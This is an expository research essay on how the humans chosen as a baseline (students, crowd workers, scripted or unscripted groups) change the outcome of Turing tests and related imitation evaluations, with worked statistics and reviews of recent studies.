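# How the Choice of Human Baseline Distorts Imitation-Based Evaluations of AI

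## What an imitation test compares

An imitation-based evaluation tests whether anyone can tell an AI system's behaviour from a human's. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether a person or a machine is answering. Every such test compares the machine with particular humans, and the result depends on which humans they are. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment in which judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. One of the machines was Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta language model instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Judges picked it as the human in 65% of games when the participants were paid crowd workers from the online platform Prolific, but in 45% when they were students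 at the University of California San Diego. The model therefore seemed more human than people in the first group and roughly as human as those in the second.

The *human baseline* is the people who supply the comparison, or the records of what they did. The *reference population* is the people the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. The two are easily confused. For example, a claim that a machine is "indistinguishable from humans" may rest on a baseline of 126 students. The *judge* is the person or program that tries to tell human from machine, and the *witnesses* are the hidden parties being judged.

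### Turing's game

Alan Turing proposed the imitation test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a question about a game.

The game begins without a machine. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, and all three communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y and, after questioning them, must say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might claim that his longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought that truthful answers were probably her best strategy. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can type the same thing.

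Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. His criterion compares two error rates, one from games with a man as the impostor and one from games with a machine. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of the paper, points out that the man's success sets the mark the machine has to reach, though some commentators have treated the man-imitates-woman game as a distraction. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a clumsy male impostor fools interrogators in 20% of games and a gifted one in 45%. A machine that fools them in 30% would beat the clumsy man and lose to the gifted one. Turing gave no hint of how good the man should be. Modern experiments usually skip the game with the man, though *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) uses his performance as its benchmark.

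Turing was also unclear about which human the machine should be compared with. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four pairings in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Read literally, the opening pages require the machine to pass for a woman, while a later passage gives the human witness's part to a man. Copeland doubts that Turing meant the machine to impersonate a woman in particular. On either reading, Turing doesn't specify the human witness's age, schooling or native language. He did describe the interrogator as "average", and in a BBC discussion broadcast in 1952 he added that the judges should not be experts on machines, but he never said anything comparable about the human witness in the conversational game.

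Oddly, Turing had been more careful two years earlier. *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) describes an experiment from one of his unpublished reports. A chess player has to tell whether the opponent is another person or a "paper machine", meaning an operator who follows written rules for choosing moves. Turing wanted both the player who judges and the human opponent to be "rather poor chess players", and he wrote that he had tried something similar. If the human opponent had been a master, the paper machine would presumably have been easy to identify, because its rules played only a "not very bad" game.

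The 1950 paper also has two asides in which the outcome depends on the human witness. Turing took the evidence for telepathy seriously, and he imagined a witness who correctly names the suit of a hidden card 130 times out of 400, while the machine, guessing, gets perhaps 104, so the interrogator identifies the machine. He also wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to play well, "at any rate against a blind man". He supposed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions, so a blind opponent would be easier to match.

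### The criterion and the prediction

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The paper's most famous number is therefore a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion, and *Who are you?* (2026), a recent study of imitation games, keeps the two separate. Some discussions have instead treated a 30% rate of wrong identifications as a pass mark. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) calls that mark arbitrary, and *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) describes it as too low. This criticism seems right, since an interrogator who is correct seven times out of ten can tell the difference.

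### Imitation is not performance

A machine can fail an imitation test by performing too well, unlike in the more familiar comparison, where people and machines take the same exam and the higher score is better. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. Judges still reason this way. In Jones and Bergen's 2026 experiments, verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate.

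The skill of the human baseline affects exams and imitation tests differently. Weaker humans make the machine look better on an exam, but in an imitation test the machine can fail to match them by performing either worse or better than they do.

### What 50% means

Turing's arrangement, with one human and one machine witness, is a *three-party test*. Its usual measure is the *win rate*, the share of trials in which the judge picks the machine as the human. The judge has to choose one of the two, so their win rates add up to 100%, and a win rate of 50% means that the judges did no better than chance. Judges who were just guessing at random would also produce 50%, so Jones and Bergen checked for this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA won only 23% of its trials, so the judges could spot a weak machine.

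Win rates above 50% are stranger. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time when given the same kind of instructions to play a character (a *persona prompt*). *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that, by the test's logic, a machine should never outperform humans, and the objection has some merit. Judges who are wrong 73% of the time are reacting to a real difference between the witnesses but mislabeling it. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem to a stranger, so some would beat others if two people competed. This reasonably explains how a machine could *seem* more human than most of its rivals, but it doesn't make the machine indistinguishable from them.

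In a *two-party test*, the judge meets a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. This format also goes back to Turing, who mentions playing the game with one player left out, like an oral exam. In the 1952 broadcast, he describes a jury that judges many times and sometimes faces a real man. The measure is the *pass rate*, the share of trials in which judges call a given witness human. Human witnesses have a pass rate too, and the human and machine rates need not add up to 100%.

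The judge in a two-party test talks to a single witness and can compare it only with a mental picture of how people talk. A 50% pass rate in such a test doesn't show that a machine is as convincing as a person, because judges may call real people human more or less than half the time. In the two-party test that Jones and Bergen ran for their 2024 paper, with 500 participants and five-minute conversations, judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and actual humans 67%. GPT-4 passed by the researchers' preregistered criterion, which compared it with chance, but it fell 13 points short of the human witnesses, a statistically significant gap. Suspicious judges lower every pass rate and trusting judges raise every one, so a machine's pass rate means little without the rate that the same judges gave to people.

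Both formats can also be run on transcripts of finished conversations. In a *displaced* test, people who took no part in the conversation read the transcript and judge. In an *inverted* test, a machine judges. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tried both on 500 transcripts from an earlier two-party experiment. The original judges were right 65% of the time, student readers 49%, and GPT-4 as judge 36%. The most convincing GPT-4 witness had a pass rate of 51% in the live games and 78% among the readers, although its words were the same. The researchers warn that the loss of live questioning may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the readers were students and the live judges were recruited through social media.

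### Comparisons without a conversation

Many evaluations use the same logic without a live game. In one family, researchers collect what people wrote, chose or answered and measure how closely the model's output resembles it. In *HAL* (2026), for instance, researchers had a language model compare the human and machine sides of Jones and Bergen's three-party transcripts and give reasons for its verdicts. From 2,735 such reasons, they derived 32 traits of human-like conversation. The humans in those transcripts were students and crowd workers trying to convince a stranger that they were human, which is not what most people do in conversation.

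In another family of tests, people or software sort human output from machine output. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), 50 psychology students worked through 20 medical dialogues, half with software as the patient and half with a person simulating a patient. Even if no student could tell the two apart, that would not show that the software talks like someone who is ill. When software does the sorting, as with detectors of machine-written text, the human baseline is a collection of human writing. The error to watch for is the *false positive*, in which the detector attributes a person's work to a machine.

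### Where the humans enter

The evaluator's most visible choice about the human baseline is whom to recruit. Jones and Bergen's students had a mean age of 21 and took part for course credit, while their crowd workers had a mean age of 39 and took part for pay. The evaluator also chooses how skilled the humans are, as in Turing's chess experiment, and what instructions they get. The persona prompt told the models what sort of person to be, but the human witnesses had no character to play. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

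Filtering comes later and is easy to overlook. *HAL* dropped every game in which either conversation ran to fewer than 50 words, on the grounds that short exchanges are obvious or uninformative. This cut the number of games from 1,116 to 557 and probably removed some of the tersest people from the human baseline. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which uses transcripts from the same experiments to test language models as judges, also keeps only the longer dialogues and has 557 pairs.

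The last choice is the judge, which affects how much of the difference between human and machine behaviour is noticed, whereas the human baseline affects the difference itself. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) formally separate the two roles in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. Their most general test has an imitator, a target and a distinguisher, and the imitator passes if the distinguisher's chance of a correct answer is at most one half plus some small margin. They note that humans are both the target and the judges in the ordinary Turing test, which is why the two roles are so easy to confuse.

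Experiments can isolate the effect of the judges by keeping the human side fixed. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), judges chose among replies from a real person and from models imitating that person. Five strangers chose one model's replies more often than the real person's, while seven acquaintances chose the real person's most often. The groups were tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction, since only the acquaintances knew the person being imitated.

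Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, did this on a much larger scale, with more than 3,800 human judges. People and GPT-5 answered questions about short stories that turn on irony, deception or misunderstanding, and judges saw one answer from each. The researchers measured success with a sensitivity score, where zero means the judge cannot tell the two apart. Human judges scored 0.27 when they had to find the human answer and 0.77 when they had to find the machine's. GPT-5, as judge, scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as typing errors and punctuation density, separated the two sources with 92.5% accuracy. The human judges mostly missed these differences in the text, so GPT-5 would have looked much closer to the human baseline than it was if Zhao and colleagues had used only human judges.

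The 65% and 45% for Llama are harder to interpret. Each participant in those experiments played four rounds as judge and four as witness, so students judged students and crowd workers judged crowd workers. The students may have been better judges or easier to recognise as human, or they may have benefited from campus knowledge that helps only when judge and witness share it. Telling these explanations apart would require having students question crowd workers and crowd workers question students.

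## How the result depends on the humans: the arithmetic

We can separate the effect of the witnesses from the effect of the judges by calculating how accurate a perfect judge would be, one who knows exactly how often people and the machine give each possible reply. Such a judge errs only because human and machine behaviour overlap, so any change in accuracy when different people serve as witnesses must come from the witnesses.

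The simplest case is one question and one reply. People answer differently from each other, and the same person may answer differently tomorrow, so the human baseline is a set of probabilities, one for each possible reply. This set is the human *distribution*, P, and the machine's distribution is Q. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, applies the same picture to detectors of machine-written text and warns that no single P describes human writing. A mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild sitting an exam have different distributions. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, point out that a machine may be undetectable against one human distribution and detectable against another. For paintings, the human distribution could come from Claude Monet, the impressionists as a group, or a class of students learning to paint like them.

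### The best any judge can do

The *total variation distance* measures how far apart P and Q are. For each possible reply x, take the difference between its two probabilities and ignore the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if people and the machine give every reply equally often, and 1 if they have no replies in common.

Now put the perfect judge in a two-party test where the hidden witness is equally likely to be a human or a machine. The chance that the witness is human and gives reply x is ½P(x), and the chance that it is a machine and gives x is ½Q(x). The judge should name whichever source gives x more often, which contributes ½ max{P(x), Q(x)} to the judge's accuracy. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them. Since the probabilities in each distribution sum to 1, adding up over all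 the replies gives

best two-party accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

No person or program can beat this figure. Schnell derives the same limit as a minimum error, ½[1 − TV(P, Q)], and stresses that the overlap between P and Q is a property of the experiment, so a better classifier can't remove it.

The distance also limits the gap between the human and machine pass rates, which can't exceed TV(P, Q) for any judge. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, the gap between people and GPT-4 was 13 percentage points. Leaving sampling error aside, the distance between the human and machine conversations was therefore at least 0.13. It could have been much larger, because real judges are imperfect and their pass rates give only a lower bound.

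### One machine, three human baselines

Suppose every reply is a stock phrase, a personal detail or a technical remark. One group of people follows a script, as call-centre staff might, and another doesn't. The probabilities below are invented, and the last row describes a human baseline drawn equally from both groups.

| Source | Stock phrase | Personal detail | Technical remark | Distance from machine | Best two-party accuracy | Best three-party accuracy |
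|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Scripted group | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Unscripted group | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 75% | 77.5% |
| Equal mixture | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 63.75% | 64% |

Against the unscripted group, the differences are 0.5 for stock phrases, 0.5 for personal details and 0 for technical remarks. Half their sum is 0.5, so the best accuracy is 75%. The judge answers "human" to a personal detail and "machine" to a stock phrase, and can only guess after a technical remark. Against the scripted group, the judge usually sees a stock phrase, which is equally common in both sources, so it doesn't help. The other two kinds of reply help slightly, and the best accuracy is 52.5%.

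For the same machine, one evaluator could truthfully report that a perfect judge could barely tell it from a human, and another that a perfect judge was right 75% of the time. The scripted and unscripted humans are also 0.5 apart, so a perfect judge could tell one group from the other 75% of the time too. By this measure, the machine is no further from the unscripted humans than the scripted humans are.

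A judge's bias toward one verdict can also change both pass rates greatly without changing the accuracy. With the scripted group, if the judge always calls stock phrases human, the machine's pass rate is 90% and the humans' is 95%. If the judge always calls them machine-made, the rates fall to 10% and 15%. Either way, the judge is right 52.5% of the time.

Mixing the groups can hide a difference. In the table, the two-party accuracy for the mixture is halfway between the figures for the two groups. In general, it can be lower than that average but never higher. If a second machine gave the three replies with the mixture's own probabilities, 0.55, 0.375 and 0.075, no judge could beat 50% against the mixed baseline. But a judge who knew which group the human came from could reach 62.5% for either group. The first machine would be easier to tell from the scripted group if it always gave that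 group's most common reply, the stock phrase, because its distance from the group would rise from 0.05 to 0.2.

In the three-party game, the judge does best by picking the witness whose reply has the higher ratio P(x)/Q(x), and has to guess when both give the same kind of reply. For the unscripted group, the ratio is 6 for a personal detail, 1 for a technical remark and 0.375 for a stock phrase. The human gives a personal detail and the machine a stock phrase with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The reverse happens with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the difference is 0.45. The other two pairs of unlike replies each add 0.05. The total, 0.55, takes the place of the distance, so the best accuracy is ½ + ½ × 0.55, or 77.5%.

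A perfect judge can't do worse with two witnesses than with one, since it could ignore one of them. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives an upper limit of ½ + TV − ½TV² on how often any detector can rank a machine text above a human one, which is equivalent to three-party accuracy. For a distance of 0.5, the best three-party accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 75%, the best two-party accuracy, to 87.5%. Unlike the two-party result, the three-party result depends on more than the distance.

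### Why longer conversations help

A single reply gives a judge very little evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the distance between the human and machine collections grows towards 1 as the judge collects more independent samples from the same source, unless P and Q are identical. By counting stock phrases across many replies, the judge can detect even a small difference in how often humans and the machine use them. In the example, ten independent replies raise the best two-party accuracy from 75% to about 97% against the unscripted group, but only from 52.5% to about 64% against the scripted group.

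Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so cutting the distance to a tenth could require a hundred times as many replies. The increase in this example is smaller, but the judge would still need over 200 replies from a scripted witness to reach 97%, which is more than a five-minute chat contains.

Independence is a strong assumption, because people are consistent. Suppose half the human witnesses are scripted and half unscripted, and each stays that way throughout. After ten replies, a perfect judge is right about 76% of the time. Now suppose instead that every witness is equally likely to follow or leave the script at each reply. The judge's best accuracy on a single reply is 63.75% in both cases, but after ten replies it reaches about 86% in the second. The judge does better there because hardly any of the witnesses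 keep sounding like the machine, whereas half of those in the first case do so however long they talk. Differences between people and variation within one person therefore have different effects on a long conversation, even when they produce the same mix of single replies.

The judge's questions matter too, since P and Q are distributions of replies to a particular question. Schnell notes that a judge who chooses each question based on the previous answers can do at least as well as one with a fixed list, and sometimes much better. A judge facing the scripted group could ask something the script doesn't cover, which someone reading a finished text can't do. More text can't make the best possible reader less accurate, but it may not help much if the extra passages are equally likely from both sources.

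### When the judge misses the difference

Real judges don't know P and Q, so a score near 50% has two possible explanations. Zhao and colleagues call them a *failure of encoding* and a *failure of readout*. In the first, the human and machine texts overlap so much that almost nothing distinguishes them. In the second, the texts differ, but the judge doesn't notice the differences or doesn't use them properly. An ordinary Turing test can't separate the two because it records only the judge's verdict.

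To separate them, Zhao and colleagues gave the same texts to human judges, GPT judges and a statistical classifier. The texts were answers to eight items from *Strange Stories*, a psychological test of how well people understand what others think. They paired human answers with GPT-4's in the first series of studies (119 pairs) and with GPT-5's in the second (120 pairs). They showed each pair in both orders, and asked some judges to find the human answer and others to find the machine's. Four people judged each combination, and each person made only one judgment, so there were 1,904 people in the first series and 1,920 in the second. GPT-4 judged the first series and GPT-5 the second, each making as many judgments as the people did.

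The measure of success was the sensitivity score d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of choosing one response. Here the habit would be saying "the first one". A *hit* is a trial in which the target comes first and the judge says "first". A *false alarm* is a trial in which the target comes second and the judge still says "first". The researchers converted both rates to z-scores, which are positions on the normal curve in units of standard deviations, and subtracted:

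d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A judge has a d′ of 0 if they say "first" equally often whether the target is first or second. A judge with no preference for either position is right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and about 84% with a d′ of 2. A negative d′ means the judge tends to pick the wrong answer.

| Judge | Machine that wrote the answers | d′ when finding the machine's answer | d′ when finding the human answer |
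|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-5 was probably closer to perfect than its scores suggest. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair, from four judgments per order. With so few judgments, the standard correction for perfect results keeps d′ below about 2.6.

The classifier measured how much information the texts contained about their source. It used the differences between the two answers on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation, redundancy and vocabulary. It identified the human answer with an accuracy of 0.983 for the GPT-4 pairs and 0.925 for the GPT-5 pairs. If these figures hold for new answers, the best possible judge would be at least this accurate, because, as Helm and colleagues explain, reducing a text to a few measurements can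 lose information about its source but can't add any. The human judges therefore scored poorly against GPT-5 mostly because they failed to use information that was in the texts.

Human judges seem to have relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges correctly took length as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers did not differ from people's in length, but judges still gave length substantial weight and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish GPT-5 from people. People who used chatbots more often were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, which fits this explanation, though frequent users may also differ from others in other ways.

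GPT-4 scored −1.11 when it had to find the human answer because it treated length as a sign of a human author. It detected a difference between the answers but used it in the wrong direction, so reversing its verdicts would have made it a fairly good judge.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the judges' stated reasons with the features that predicted their choices. GPT-5 named many of the right features but sometimes got the direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of a machine, but it was more likely to judge detailed text to be human. The traits in *HAL* also came from a language model's explanations, so they call for some caution.

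All these scores also depend on who wrote the human answers. Before exclusions, 50 people wrote answers for the first series and a new group of 53 for the second. The researchers kept only fully correct answers, so that judges couldn't identify the human by a misunderstanding. This removed about a quarter of the 400 human answers in the first series but only one of GPT-4's 120. It was a sensible way to focus on style, but it limits the baseline to people who understood the story. Typing errors were among the most useful clues in the GPT-5 pairs, so giving the writers a spellchecker would probably have lowered the 0.925 score without any change to GPT-5.

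The comparison between generations has a related weakness, because the human writers changed as well as the model. Zhao and colleagues interpret the fall from 0.983 to 0.925 as a sign that GPT-5 writes more like a person than GPT-4 does. That is plausible, particularly given the change in length. Pairing GPT-5's answers with those of the original 50 people would show how much of the fall came from the model.

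### Finding no difference is not finding equality

In many imitation tests, a model passes if the judges' accuracy is not significantly different from chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) used this criterion for a three-party test in Finnish. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed. But with only 36 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%, if an undecided verdict counts as half right. The result is compatible both with judges who can't tell the model from a human and with judges who are right two times out of three.

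Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the study was too small or its data too variable to find one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, adds that nothing is detectable in a small enough evaluation. An evaluator who wants a machine to pass therefore has a perverse incentive to recruit fewer judges.

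An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim of similarity. The usual method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains it for psychologists. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the range of differences too small to matter. For a Turing test, this might be an accuracy between 40% and 60%. The evaluator then tests two hypotheses, that the true accuracy is 60% or more and that it is 40% or less. Rejecting both supports the conclusion that it is in between. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

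For the Finnish test, that interval is roughly 38% to 65%, so the data would fail to show equivalence with this margin. They don't show that the judges could tell the difference either. This is one of four outcomes Lakens distinguishes, according to whether the data show a difference and whether they show equivalence. Data can also show both. With thousands of verdicts, an evaluator might establish that judges are right 51% of the time, which is better than chance but probably by too little to matter.

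Narrow margins require a lot of data. By Lakens's formula, even if the judges are just guessing, an evaluator needs about 215 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is within 10 points of 50%. A margin of 5 points requires about 860.

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) reports an equivalence test on about that scale. The paper's system, also called BEAGLE, simulates beginners learning to program. The researchers showed 71 people 12 animated recordings each of code being written, half from real students and half from BEAGLE. Of the 852 judgments, 52.8% were correct, just short of a significant difference from chance (p = 0.053). The d′ was 0.15, and the equivalence test placed it within a margin of ±0.3 (p = 0.038). For an unbiased judge, a d′ of 0.3 in this two-party format corresponds to about 56% accuracy.

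This is better evidence than a non-significant result, but it does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the recordings are "perceptually indistinguishable". The best estimate is a small difference, and a margin of ±0.2 would have changed the outcome. The calculation also appears to treat the 852 judgments as independent, although each person made 12 of them. The real recordings came from a pilot study with only 13 student sessions, so a different set of students might have changed the result.

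An equivalence test on verdicts also can't rule out that the judges missed a detectable difference. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people trying to identify the human answer had a d′ of 0.27, which would fall within BEAGLE's margin if we ignored the uncertainty. GPT-5 had a d′ of 2.01 on the same pairs.

There is no universal rule for choosing the margin. Tomek and colleagues recommend that researchers justify it by the consequences of a difference of that size. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) derives it from the humans. Its test compares how well a group of people labelling data agree with each other before and after a language model replaces one of them. The margin is a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the typical variation between people. This is less arbitrary than a conventional cut-off, and it seems fair not to ask a machine to agree with people more closely than they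 agree among themselves. But it gives the human baseline a second way to affect the result. A group whose agreement varies widely produces a wider margin, so the same model could pass with that group and fail with a more consistent one.

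## Students, crowd workers and invented personas in live conversation tests

When told only to convince the judge that it was human, GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's 2026 test with crowd workers and failed it with students. It won 42% of its games among crowd workers, which was not significantly below chance, and 28% among students, which was. The other five machine witnesses also did worse among students, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, although GPT-4.5's gap alone could be luck, since it played only 76 and 65 games.

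### One test, two populations

Jones and Bergen first ran the experiment with 126 psychology students and then repeated it with 158 crowd workers, who received $13.75 for about 50 minutes. The judge saw a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and sent the first message to each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which one was human. A typical conversation had eight messages, including the judge's own, so the judge saw about four replies each from the person and the machine.

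Each judge was scheduled to talk to four machines. The first three were GPT-4.5 and Llama, both with the persona prompt, and one of those two models with minimal instructions. The fourth was a control, either ELIZA or an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, given minimal instructions. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below chance in both groups. The table gives the win rates for all 1,023 games.

| Machine witness | Win rate among students | Win rate among crowd workers | Difference (points) |
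|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 6 |
| Llama with persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 19 |
| Llama, minimal prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 21 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 14 |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 9 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 9 |
| All games | 39% (175 of 447) | 53% (304 of 576) | 14 |

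Across all games, students identified the human 61% of the time and crowd workers 47% of the time. When each machine is considered separately, the difference between the two groups is statistically clear only for Llama, with both prompts.

The results for three of the machines depended on which population was tested. Llama with the persona beat the human witnesses among crowd workers but only matched them among students. Both models with minimal prompts statistically matched the humans in one group and did clearly worse in the other. Only GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the humans in both groups.

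Pooling students and crowd workers hides the difference between their results. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, gives Llama's win rate as 56% and calls the model statistically indistinguishable from the humans. But 56% is an average of 65% with crowd workers and 45% with students, weighted by how many games each group played. It would have been lower if Jones and Bergen had recruited more students.

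Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game had to last 15 minutes. In this experiment, 205 crowd workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), Llama 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA 17% (16 of 95). GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance after a correction for multiple tests, and Llama's was not significantly different from chance.

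Extending the games from five minutes to fifteen didn't enable crowd workers to spot either model. Llama's win rate was nine points lower than in the five-minute crowd-worker games, but the participants were different and a drop of that size could be sampling error. No students played the longer games. Llama had won only 45% of its five-minute games with students, so they were more likely than crowd workers to identify it in fifteen.

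### Better judges or more recognisable witnesses?

Because students judged only students and crowd workers judged only crowd workers, the experiments can't show whether the gap came from the judges or the witnesses.

The machine's instructions also changed slightly. The student version of the prompt listed current psychology courses and said the machine lived in San Diego. The crowd-worker version described the pay and assigned a random American city. But *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) points out that the text describing the character differed in only one word, with "SONA", the psychology department's recruitment system, replacing "Prolific" in the student version.

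A crossed design would add the two missing combinations. The next table shows roughly what Llama's win rate would be in each if one explanation accounted for the whole gap between 45% and 65%.

| Explanation | Students judge crowd workers | Crowd workers judge students |
|---|---|---|
| Students are better judges | 45% | 65% |
| Students are more recognisable witnesses | 65% | 45% |
| Students share knowledge with each other | 65% | 65% |

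The truth is probably a mixture. About 95 games in each combination would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between any two combinations, so the experiment would be smaller than the one Jones and Bergen ran. The researchers would have to keep the machine's instructions the same throughout, or match them to the human witness. They would also have to decide what to tell the judges about the witnesses, since student judges will ask different questions if they think the witness attends their university.

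Jones and Bergen suggest the third explanation. Students could draw on *common ground*, meaning the culture, language and experiences they shared with the witness, and check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. This is plausible, and it fits the small study *Individual Turing Test*, in which acquaintances picked out the real person's replies more often than strangers did. But Jones and Bergen leave open how much common ground helps, and they note that most students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

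The analysis of the judges' questions fits this explanation less well. Students asked more logic and maths questions, while crowd workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. Students were more accurate under every strategy but one, and the largest differences were for logic and maths, where campus knowledge doesn't help, and for current events.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the students were better judges whatever they asked. But the students would show the same advantage if the student witnesses were simply easier to recognise, because that would make every line of questioning more successful.

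Age is another possible explanation, since the crowd workers were on average almost twice as old as the students. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, older judges were less accurate. But in 2026, age didn't predict accuracy among the crowd workers, whose ages varied widely. Neither did knowledge of language models or frequent chatbot use. These analyses cover only the judges' characteristics, so they don't rule out an effect of the witnesses' age.

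Students can also be easy to fool. In the published version of the 2024 study, Jones, Bergen and two colleagues added a two-party test with undergraduates. Judges called GPT-4o human 77% of the time and real people human 71% of the time. The two groups can't be compared directly because the crowd workers in the original experiment had faced the older GPT-4.

The transcripts of the 2026 games are public, which allows an easier check. Students and crowd workers could judge each other's games, or one program could judge both sets. *Inverse Turing Bench* already uses language models to judge 557 of these pairs, and scoring the two populations separately would compare them under the same judge. However, the transcripts still contain the original judges' questions, so if the students drew out more revealing answers, their witnesses would be easier for any later reader to recognise.

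### How often people pass as people

People do surprisingly badly in two-party tests, where they have a pass rate of their own.

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest of these tests, an online game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed which it was. They identified bots correctly 60% of the time, so bots passed as human 40% of the time, compared with 73% for human partners.

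Players who were rude or vulgar passed as human 87% of the time, compared with 69% for very polite players. Vulgar bots were also harder to spot, and players correctly identified them only 52% of the time. People chose how to behave in the game, so these correlations don't prove that swearing makes anyone seem more human. But they suggest that recruiting only very polite people, rather than only rude ones, would lower the human baseline by perhaps 18 percentage points.

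The players also had no particular reason to seem human. Many pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages, but people who used such phrases still passed as human 75% of the time. The players most often mistaken for bots reused replies that bots had given them in earlier games.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) separated the roles of judge and witness and told the human witnesses to convince the judge that they were human. They recruited volunteers through social media and analysed 4,730 games of up to five minutes. People passed 66% of the time, and GPT-4 with its best prompt passed 49.7% of the time. The table also includes their later two-party tests.

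| Test | Human pass rate | Machine pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?*, online players | 73% | 40% (all bots) |
| 2023, volunteers | 66% | 50% (GPT-4, best prompt) |
| 2024, crowd workers | 67% | 54% (GPT-4) |
| Later replication, students | 71% | 77% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4's 54% met the standard of chance but fell short of the standard set by people. Jones and Bergen had already compared these standards in 2023, calling the comparison with people more stringent but possibly unfair, because the machine has to deceive while people need only be honest. In the first version of that paper, they observed that the three-party game merges the two standards, since the machine wins half its games if and only if the human also wins half.

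People fail these tests about a third of the time, partly because some of the 2023 volunteers pretended to be machines. Judges also leaned towards calling witnesses AI, perhaps because they assumed few humans were online. The researchers removed 2,104 games in which the judge had just met three machines in a row, since players reported this made them expect another machine.

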